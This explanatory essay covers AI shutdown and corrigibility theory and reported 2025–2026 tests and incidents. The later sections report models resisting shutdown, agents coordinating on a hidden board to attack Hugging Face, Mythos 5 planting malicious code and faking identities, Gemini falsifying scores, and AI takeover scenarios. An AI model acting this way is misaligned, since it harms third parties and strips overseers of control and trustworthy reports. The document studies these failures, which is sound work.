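A low reward for shutdown makes the agent block the button, and a high one makes it provoke a press, perhaps by doing something alarming. The bottom row shows utility indifference, an idea Soares and colleagues took from their co-author, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong. The designer adds a correction to the shutdown reward so that, after any action, the agent expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. The agent therefore gains nothing by spending resources to change the odds of a press.

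The correction to the agent's reward has to be updated as the agent makes its choices. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey describes a simpler version that corrects the reward only once the agent has reached a state where the shutdown button matters. Such an agent may still have an incentive to avoid those states, or to turn itself into an agent without a button.

Even the better version has two serious flaws. Until someone presses the button, the agent acts exactly as if nobody ever will, so it has no reason to prepare for a shutdown. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent writing software for heavy construction machinery. If leaving out the stop command saved the slightest effort, the agent would leave it out, however dangerous the machinery would be in a shutdown. A military agent writing control software for a thousand drones would have the same incentive.

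The agent may also "manage the news" by arranging for the button to be pressed when things go badly. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the value of an unpressed button is 10. The correction gives the agent the same amount if the arm presses the button, so it expects 10 in every case. An agent that could not reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

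Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt later concluded in *Human Control* (2023) that indifference can be enough if the agent's normal conduct already keeps the human watchful and able to shut down the agent and anything it has built. Those are large assumptions, since they include much of what the designer wanted indifference to achieve.

Soares and colleagues were also wary of relying on penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button, because an agent with a reason to deceive would search for forms of deception that the penalties did not cover. They compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They wanted a system with no incentive to deceive or to block the button, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to build one.

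### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different source of restraint, the machine's uncertainty about what people want. In their game, a robot considers an action worth U to a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it does not know U. It can act without asking her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

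A human who judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, that is at least U and at least 0. The same must hold for the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0.

Deferring to the human is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U, the action's value to her, could be either positive or negative, because her decision gives the robot information it lacks.

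Suppose the action is an attack on what looks like an enemy missile launcher but may be a civilian lorry. The attack is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Attacking at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Deferring to a perfect commander, who stops every bad attack, has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

If she errs with probability p, she allows a good attack with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − p) − 8p = 6 − 14p. The second column repeats the calculation for a machine that is 95 per cent sure the attack is good.

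| | 60 per cent sure | 95 per cent sure |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect commander | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a commander who errs with probability p | 6 − 14p | 9.5 − 10.5p |
| Deferring is best while p is below | 3/7, or about 0.43 | about 0.095 |

The doubtful machine should defer even to a rather poor commander, because otherwise it would do nothing. The confident machine should bypass any commander who is wrong more than about one time in ten, and many people in the experiments on automation bias were wrong more often than that. The case for deferring weakens as the machine becomes more confident or the commander less reliable, and a fast war could cause both.

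A flat error rate is a simplification, because the human in the original paper makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Even if the commander wrongly vetoes 12 per cent of good attacks and wrongly allows only 2 per cent of bad ones, though, deferring to her is worth about 8.3 to the confident machine, slightly less than attacking at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not have the off switch, such as a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. But a machine could wrongly judge a competent commander unfit to have it.

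Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then ask about everything and achieve little. Giving the human more information doesn't always help either. Garber and colleagues found that it can make the machine less likely to wait when the human and the machine see different things.

The result also depends on the machine already trying to serve the human's interests. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls this a difficult open problem and offers a method meant to make any goal compatible with shutdown. Uncertainty alone is not enough to make a machine accept being stopped. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure whether opiates or stimulants do it better. It would learn the answer from people but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

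In the game, the robot learns only from the human's decision. A machine with its own sensors might do better to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide whether to act.

### Why useful agents tend to care about the switch

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) examines which features of an agent lead it to interfere with its shutdown button. The paper uses "prefer" only to describe behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose the first over the second.

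An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers the button to be pressed will try to make that happen. Thornley proves this for agents that meet modest conditions, such as having consistent preferences, thinking at least one step ahead, and not caring for its own sake whether they interfere with the button.

A designer would therefore like an agent with no preference about when it shuts down. Thornley proves that this is hard to combine with usefulness. Imagine an agent that can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning it ranks any two options or treats them as exactly equal, it can lack a preference in at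 most 6 of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has something to gain by influencing whether the shutdown button is pressed.

The more patient an AI agent is, the more it will sacrifice early on to control its shutdown button later. But a useful agent needs some patience, because it must sometimes accept less now to get more later, and a system that plans a six-month campaign needs a great deal.

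Thorstad objects that these proofs leave out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street may still drop it when told to. A request to stop can also warn the agent that continuing would be disastrous, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to obey, because ignoring a request itself goes against those wishes.

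This is a fair criticism of any argument that goes straight from the proofs to catastrophe. But it assumes that training has already given the agent enough concern for people, and Thornley doubts anyone could confirm this. The criticism is also weakest in war, where an agent may have good reason to suspect that the enemy sent the request.

### An agent that ignores how long it will last

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to train agents to have incomplete preferences. They would have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. A person's preferences can also be incomplete. She might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the mint has chocolate chips, even though she prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

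For example, an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips gives up one paperclip by resisting shutdown, but becomes much more likely to run for longer.

| | Chance of an early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because it expects to make 1.8 paperclips if it resists and only 1.2 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 in a short life and 3 instead of 2 in a long one, so it allows shutdown. The proposal is appealing because it works even on an agent with a thoroughly bad goal.

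Thornley answers several objections. Someone might exploit the agent's incomplete preferences through a series of trades that leaves it worse off, but the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. The agent might block a shutdown by accident, for example by building its factory on top of the only shutdown button, so people should keep several buttons. It might also build other agents that resist shutdown, but copying itself would be easier, and the copies would share its neutrality.

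The case is harder if the agent treats surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its own power. It might then expect to achieve far more in a long life after resisting than in an equally long one after giving way, so allowing shutdown would no longer be the better option at every length of life. Thornley expects such an agent to put few resources into resisting, and so rarely to succeed. This prediction about future agents is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

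The method has worked in small simulated worlds where agents collect coins. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, trained agents that chose at random between short and long games and collected nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. Thorstad thinks the method sacrifices a lot, because the agent would still choose the short game about half the time even if a longer one offered a thousand times as many coins.

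The drawback could be greater still for a weapon. If sinking ends a boat's operation in the same way as a shutdown, a boat trained like this would not burn extra fuel to dodge a torpedo, because that would be using resources to keep itself running longer. The navy could try to train it to be neutral about its own side's stop orders but not about torpedoes. The boat would then have to learn which endings were legitimate, and the proposal was attractive largely because it didn't require such complicated training.

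### Ranking obedience above the mission

Another approach keeps the mission but ranks it below obedience. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions across a broad class of situations. Nayebi then replaces the single reward with five, in strict order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Each reward outweighs those below it by so much that no success at the task could make up for bypassing the human.

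*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for "non-Archimedean" values, meaning values that no amount of a lesser value can outweigh. Such values address the problem of the confident machine in the off-switch game. Under Nayebi's ranking, the machine waits even if it is 95 per cent sure and the commander is unreliable.

The proof is exact for a single decision. For a series of decisions, Nayebi gives a limit on the probability of failure when the agent has learned its values imperfectly. By the paper's formulas, the conditions for this limit can hold only if the agent values each step at less than a ninth of the one before. The limit also grows at least ninefold with each added step, so after ten steps even a tiny error in the learned values could make it meaningless. An agent that discounts the future so heavily has almost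 none of the patience that Thornley considers necessary for useful work, so the result has little bearing on a weapon on a nine-hour mission.

Nayebi also accepts that engineers would have to measure honesty, access to the switch and side effects accurately. He concedes that current methods work for short conversations but not yet for agents that use tools for hours. As with penalties, an agent could satisfy a faulty measure of "keeping the switch working" without keeping it working.

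An enemy who can alter the agent creates another problem. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide, for every possible altered agent, whether it will ever misbehave. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. One can build an agent that misbehaves exactly when a given program stops, so a perfect safety test would solve the halting problem. Engineers can still verify particular, simpler agents, or check any agent over a limited number of steps. But a navy that recovered a captured boat would be wiser to replace its software than to inspect it.

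*The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that, rather than rely on an agent's cooperation, regulators should require permissions that limit what it can do before anyone needs to stop it, and outside controls that work whether or not it cooperates. For a weapon, these could include a small fuel tank, or a separate circuit that cuts power to the guns.

### Which stop order should a weapon obey?

Most of this theory assumes a single stop button and people who agree about when to press it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) defines corrigibility in terms of authorised parties, but its proofs cover only worlds without hostile forces. They therefore don't cover war, where a weapon has to obey its own side's order to stop but ignore the same order from the enemy.

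Suppose that ignoring a real stop order does 20 times as much harm as obeying a fake one. The admiral's boats should then obey any stop order with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being real. If the admiral needs to stop them on one mission in 100, and the enemy can send a convincing fake on half of the others, only about 2 per cent of stop orders would be real. The boats would do best to ignore them all, including hers. If they could detect all but one in 1,000 of the fakes, about 95 per cent of the remaining orders would be real, and the boats should obey them.

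Digital signatures can work well for verifying orders. The admiral signs her order with a secret key, and the boats check it with a matching public key that cannot produce signatures. A date or serial number stops the enemy from replaying an old order. A simple separate device should do the checking, because an agent that has reason to carry on may look for faults in the order.

A signature proves only that someone used the key, which an enemy might have stolen or forced an officer to use. A signature also doesn't help when no message arrives. In the off-switch game, jamming removes the machine's option of deferring to a human, so it can only act or switch off. It would attack if it were confident that it should, and otherwise switch off.

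A corrigible boat would at least treat the lost link as a broken safety measure and try to restore it, perhaps by sailing out of the jammed area, whereas an indifferent boat would not try. It is unclear how far a corrigible boat should go. Soares and colleagues ask how much an agent should sacrifice to preserve its ability to shut down, and note that it should not do so without limit, because it could spend all its time checking its own switch.

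Stopping an AI system instantly in the middle of a task can be dangerous. A construction robot might drop its load on someone. An armed autonomous boat that cut its engines in a strait could drift into a tanker or fall into enemy hands, so its makers would have to define a safe stop, such as locking the guns and sailing home.

The chain of command may be in dispute. Thornley (2024) assumes that all humans want the same things, but admits that this is false. During a coup, the president and the defence minister might each hold a valid key and send opposite orders. A navy could have its boats obey a stop order from either official but require both to agree before an attack. That is a sensible default for offensive weapons, but for air defences it would let one disloyal official leave a city open to bombing.

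### Obedience to a criminal

Weapons that did exactly what their rightful commander ordered would carry out a massacre if the commander ordered one. Human armies put some limit on such crimes because soldiers can refuse. In August 1991, members of the Soviet Union's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed soon afterwards. A tyrant with perfectly obedient machines would not need to persuade anyone. Nayebi proves more abstractly that an agent can be fully corrigible and still do more harm than good. The guarantee that Nayebi's design does net good assumes that a human will switch the agent off whenever its action looks harmful, which a criminal commander would not do.

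One reply is that corrigibility does not require a system to carry out every order. A weapon could refuse to attack a village and still stop whenever its commander told it to. Such a refusal leaves people in control, unlike a refusal to stop. But corrigibility also covers redirection, so a commander authorized to change the weapon's software could remove its refusal and repeat the order. An army could guard against this by letting field commanders stop a weapon but requiring several independent institutions to approve changes to its software. This safeguard would work only as long as those institutions remained independent.

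An order to stop an AI system can also be a crime. For example, a commander could switch off a city's air defences to let an ally bomb a rebellious district. A rule that AI systems must always stop when ordered would allow some abuses like this. Exempting defensive systems could prevent such abuses, but would make those systems harder to stop when they malfunction.

A machine built to obey only good commanders would have to judge its commander and be able to resist her. An enemy with forged evidence could turn it against an innocent commander, and its makers could have given it bad judgment without knowing. If a corrigible machine serves a criminal, other people may still be able to remove the criminal from command or cut off their access to the machine. But nobody can correct a machine that wrongly decides its commander is a criminal and is strong enough to resist everyone who disagrees.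 This favours corrigibility while people cannot verify a machine's judgment, but only where courts, legislatures and other officers can still remove a commander.

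## Do today's AI systems stop when told to and keep within their limits?

The best-known experiments on whether current AI systems resist being stopped come from Palisade Research, an American nonprofit. In 2025 it gave language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down, so a model that accepted shutdown could not finish the list. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and carried on.

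Thorstad summarises Palisade's results for 13 models. Three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When Palisade told the models beforehand to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when told to allow shutdown even if the task suffered. Its rate dropped to 2 per cent only when Palisade told it that the order took priority over "literally any other instruction".

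Palisade also found more resistance when the order to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets from whoever deploys it, than when it was in a user's message. With the order in the system prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in 23.4 per cent of 1,000 runs. A small replication published by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, found about 15 per cent in 100 runs. An armed force would want the opposite, since its rules about when to cease fire are mostly standing orders.

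### Survival or an unfinished task?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* argues that the models were mostly confused about which instruction took priority, rather than trying to survive. The researchers rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance order about shutdown | 7% |
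| Advance order to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Order to allow shutdown takes precedence over all others | 100% |
| Same order, and Gemini will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No order of precedence, but shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

Gemini complied immediately in 7 per cent of runs. The researchers counted anything else as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so Gemini did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93 per cent. In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs. BlueDot tried similar wording on o4-mini and saw no resistance in 100 runs.

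A drive to survive should have been most visible when Gemini learned it would be wiped, but it wasn't. Palisade's researchers largely agree. They say they never claimed the models wanted to survive, and they think the models were mainly trying to finish the task.

For a commander, though, the two explanations lead to much the same problem. Gemini had nothing left to do in the last version of the test, whereas an admiral who recalls her boats is almost always interrupting a mission. A boat that ignored her to sink one more ship would be no better than one that ignored her to save itself. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy, because stating clearly which instructions take priority can fix confusion about them.

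A commenter on Google DeepMind's post doubted that this remedy would help much. The commenter argued that current models may give explicit instructions more weight than the advantages of staying switched on, and that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful step that might help with a task. A member of the team replied that the results neither ruled this out nor supported it.

The test has other weaknesses. Thorstad points out that it was a single task in which resisting did no significant harm, and that most of the 13 models gave little cause for concern once they had clear orders. Gemini also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, doing so in 33 per cent of its failures without an advance order and 89 per cent of the smaller number that occurred with one. Even a model that complies 1,000 times out of 1,000 could have a true failure rate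 of about 3 in 1,000, so a navy with 2,000 boats run by such a model could not rule out that about six would ignore an order to stop.

People may also rely on one AI system to tell them whether to shut down another. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which models assessed another model that would be shut down if it scored too low. Gemini 3 Pro marked wrong answers as correct to lift the other model above the threshold, and made up technical reasons for doing so. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the tasks. The University of California researchers suggested to Fortune that models may be imitating human loyalty or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If a model openly refuses, people can find another assessor, but a false score may leave a faulty system running without anyone knowing.

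### What developers say they train for

Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should behave, gives very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown. If someone steals the model, Claude should stop helping but still not resist shutdown. This resembles the rule that a weapon may refuse to attack a village but must always stop when told to. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, so a model trained for a specialised purpose might follow different rules.

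OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 versions, forbids models from pursuing self-preservation or evading shutdown as ends in themselves. That wording would not clearly cover Palisade's test, in which the model evaded shutdown in order to finish the maths. Another rule comes closer to covering it, requiring an agent to work within an agreed scope, with a timer that ends the work unless the user renews it, and to pass the same limits on to any agent it delegates to.

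Google's nearest equivalent, its Frontier Safety Framework, is a policy on testing and safeguards and does not describe how Gemini should behave. Since 2025 it has covered the risk that a misaligned model could interfere with its operators' ability to direct, modify or shut it down.

All three documents describe the companies' goals. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models fell far short of them.

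### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

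Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, so they looked for a way to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary with the same title that they had a universal method within four hours. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had got their answers, and hundreds of them attacked another company, Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not put that check in place.

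Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR found at least one that judged the plan malicious and stayed out. Others deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the group, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, although some already expected to be disqualified. The agents also had their own signals for coordinating work, including HOLD, VETO and STOP.

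OpenAI could not use those signals because, Fortune (2026) reports, it did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Activity on the board had fallen sharply by the end of 13 July, after many agents' runs ended early the day before. METR does not know why so many ended together, so it is unclear whether people stopped the attack. OpenAI later said that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, which was unreleased, and restricted researchers' access to it.

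At least two human controls had failed. The barriers between the agents did not isolate them, and nobody who could have intervened knew what they were doing. METR could not establish why, because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the safeguards worked. The agreement also excluded two matters that Greenblatt mentions: agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. OpenAI chose the dates and could redact non-public material, although METR says its report notes any redactions that removed information important to its conclusions.

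The investigation also shows how hard it is to supervise so many agents. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits and had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. One of them described another agent's deceptive action without making clear that it was malicious. A headquarters using thousands of agents would face the same difficulty and would not have weeks to work out what they had done.

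### An attack on a real software project

Later that month, AI agents took action against real people or organisations during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Agents took 19 such actions across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

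In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people messages meant to trick them into running malicious code. AISI had never seen a model target people in this way.

AISI had left the internet on so that agents could download tools, and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models grew more capable. The developers' filters against cyberattacks were off, as is usual in such tests. A mistake in the instructions for some runs made the agent think it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought that models with safety training needed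 this instruction.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. No one had been monitoring the runs as they happened. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Outside AISI, the maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

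Such serious cases seem to be rare, at least in the records that companies have searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed the fourth, from January, which Anthropic found only in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to do anything similar, so the result does not show how often Claude would fail when it had the chance. The late discovery is also a warning, because for seven months nobody knew that there was anything to stop.

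### Why Mythos 5 kept attacking

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident offline to find out whether better information would have stopped the model. They edited the summary it used to track its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

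With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When they added a section to the summary headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in only three of 25 runs. The explicit order helped a great deal, as in the shutdown tests, but was not reliable. An order directly from an operator might have worked better than a note in the model's own summary.

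Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because every clearly invalid argument that Mythos 5 gave about the maintainer supported carrying on. For example, it took a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers think a push towards completing tasks caused this, but they didn't have enough information about the model's training to show it.

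A system's actions can contradict its answers, which makes questioning it a less reliable way to check it. An officer could ask a planning system whether a building is a school and get the right answer, and the system could still put the building on a target list. Six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked in situations where they had said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

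### Newer models attack less

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
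| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at the bottom both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be difficult. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 with the same priorities might well attack, and OpenAI's later models did attack more often.

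Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5 and gave the right reasons for their behaviour. But they also raised the possibility that someone was testing their conduct far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from better detection of tests. GPT-6 Astra poses a related problem, because it stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might or might not behave better on the real internet.

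A good test result can be much weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model never attacks in 100 runs. If it believed every run was real, its true attack rate is probably below 3 per cent. If it suspected a test in 80 of them, only the other 20 provide much evidence of how it behaves unobserved, and 20 clean runs are compatible with an attack rate as high as 14 per cent.

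Järviniemi and colleagues also rely heavily on what models write in their reasoning and answers, and acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either. For example, if training penalised a model for writing about shortcuts, the model might learn to take them without mentioning them. Its written reasoning would then be much weaker evidence of the reasons for its actions.

### From a test machine to a weapon

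These results hardly apply to a simple munition that homes in on radar signals, because it does not plan and cannot reason about a stop order. They matter most for general-purpose models that carry out long tasks, including those in command systems. Armed forces already use such models. The American military used Claude in Maven, for example, although there it supported human decisions and did not act on its own.

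The percentages would not apply to war, where tasks, instructions and equipment would all be different. Some of the conditions behind the July incidents could still recur there. Both incidents involved hard or impossible tasks, and a losing army will set many of those. AISI had switched off filters against cyberattacks, and a military customer would probably want the same filters off, since it may want the system to carry out cyberattacks. But armed forces write much more explicit limits into their orders than AISI did, and explicit orders reduced misbehaviour in almost every test.

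Confusing tests with reality would be especially dangerous in a weapon. Armed forces train in simulations, so a system might dismiss real civilians as part of an exercise, as Mythos 5 dismissed the maintainer. A system might also behave well in exercises because it recognised them. A navy could reduce the second problem by recalling boats at random during real patrols, so that a test of the stop order looked exactly like a real one. The navy would lose some patrols this way, and it could hardly run such tests during a battle.

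AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. It could end the July runs without the agents' cooperation because it controlled the machines they ran on. An army could do the same with planning software in its own data centre, if it noticed the problem and could manage without the software. It could not do this with software on a boat beyond radio contact. AISI took an hour, which was fast enough partly because the malicious code had to wait for a person to approve it, whereas a missile needs no further approval once launched.

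## Could humans lose command in a conflict with AI systems themselves?

Humans may still be able to physically stop an AI system that ignores an order to stop. AISI ended its July runs by shutting off the machines its agents ran on, and an army could bomb a data centre. So humans might stay in command even if some AI systems were not corrigible, as long as humans could defeat the ones that resisted.

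Franzen, a journalist who has covered technology for nearly 20 years, thinks humans could stay in command, because a powerful AI would value humanity and because people would have comparable AIs on their side if it attacked anyway. These two reasons are independent. If he were wrong about the AI's values but right about the defences, people would have to fight to stay in command, but they would succeed. He worries more about people using AI to hurt other people.

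Two points that Franzen doesn't rely on make the case even stronger. Steckler noted that people operate most military equipment and keep it locked up. An AI would also lose something in a war, so even one that didn't care about people might prefer a deal.

### Would a powerful AI value humanity?

Franzen's first argument infers an AI's values from its intelligence. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the research institute MIRI. They think superintelligent AI would very probably pursue the wrong goals, and expect human extinction if anyone builds it with anything like current methods.

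Mythos 5 is evidence against Franzen's view, because it kept attacking even though it usually acknowledged, when asked, that this would harm a real person. But newer models from the same company hardly ever attacked, so greater ability doesn't inevitably bring bad behaviour either. Training seems to matter a great deal, but nobody knows whether it will work on much more capable systems.

Even an AI that valued humanity might not obey it. Elon Musk expects superintelligence to make people "like pet Labradors", according to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Owners may love their pets without obeying them. Franzen's argument, if correct, is a reason to expect humans to survive, but not to stay in command.

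### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, argues that AI systems of roughly human ability could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He considers only whether they would succeed if they worked together, not whether they would want to.

He bases his estimate of their numbers on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. By his figures, a company that had just trained the first AI able to do any remote worker's job could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The estimate comes from a forecast for 2036, and it would be lower if each copy needed more computing power, but even a hundredth of that number would be several million workers.

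These copies would also need a physical base where they could run servers and build weapons without anyone shutting them down. Karnofsky suggests that they could make money by trading, recruit human allies through payment or blackmail, or hide their activity on a company's own servers. They would mostly behave well until they were ready, because people could otherwise destroy the few places that held most of the servers. In time, their base might become dangerous enough that governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

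The claim that AI systems could secure a foothold is the least convincing part of the argument today. Breaking into a computer is much easier than keeping control of it after its owner notices, and a data centre needs electricity, cooling and spare parts. But armed forces could give AI that foothold if competition led them to put it in charge of drones and bases.

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would coordinate and doesn't try to prove it. An obvious objection is that AIs with different aims would not work together, and that some might side with people. He replies that if the AIs were willing to work together against humanity, only the total strength of each side would matter. That is true, but it doesn't show that the AIs would be willing to work together.

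AI systems with very different aims could still form an alliance, as Britain and the Soviet Union did against Germany. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also worked together, but they had the same developer and similar tasks, so the attack is better evidence about copies of one model than about models from rival companies.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which twenty people can overpower a man with six bullets, but only if they coordinate. Goldstein therefore suggests building AI systems with a wide range of designs, so that they think differently and find it harder to coordinate.

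### A defence that nobody can check

Suppose a hostile AI is attacking a country's power grid, and a minister is using another AI to defend it. The defending AI proposes hundreds of countermeasures a minute, some of which would destroy computers in hospitals and banks. The minister can approve or refuse any of them, but she cannot tell which ones are necessary, and she cannot switch off the defending AI without losing the grid.

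The minister, like the general who could not check her targeting software, depends almost entirely on how well the defender's aims match hers. If they match, she may win the war and keep her position. But she would win because somebody had trained the defender well, perhaps years earlier, and she could not confirm this during the attack.

Several AI defenders would help a commander if they were not copies of one program, because copies could all fail together. Suppose she has ten independent models, each with a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would make it act against her. The chance that at least half are faulty is about 1 in 600, so she could compare their advice and trust the majority. Real models would be less independent, because companies train them on similar data by similar methods.

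A well-meaning AI defender could also weaken a human commander's control. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI that has to protect people's welfare can still have reason to leave them with authority in name only. If the commander's veto might interfere with the AI's work, the AI could achieve more by managing what she sees so that she rarely wants to use it. She could prevent some of this by having people who don't rely on the AI check a sample of its claims, if the attack left them time.

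### Why the two sides might settle

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so there is usually some division of the stakes that each would prefer to fighting. The philosopher Goldstein applies this idea, the bargaining model of war, to a conflict between humanity and AI systems of roughly equal power.

Let everything in dispute be worth 1. Suppose the AI would win a war with probability 0.7, and the war would cost each side 0.1. By fighting, the AI expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and humanity expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Any settlement that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 is therefore at least as good as war for both. (Goldstein subtracts the cost from the winner's prize instead, which changes the figures slightly but still leaves a range of possible settlements.)

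The model gives a reason to hope for peace even if the AI doesn't value people at all, but little support for the claim that humans would stay in command. In this example, humanity would get no more than 40 per cent of what was in dispute. If the dispute were about who controls the world's armed forces, humanity would avoid war by giving up most of that control.

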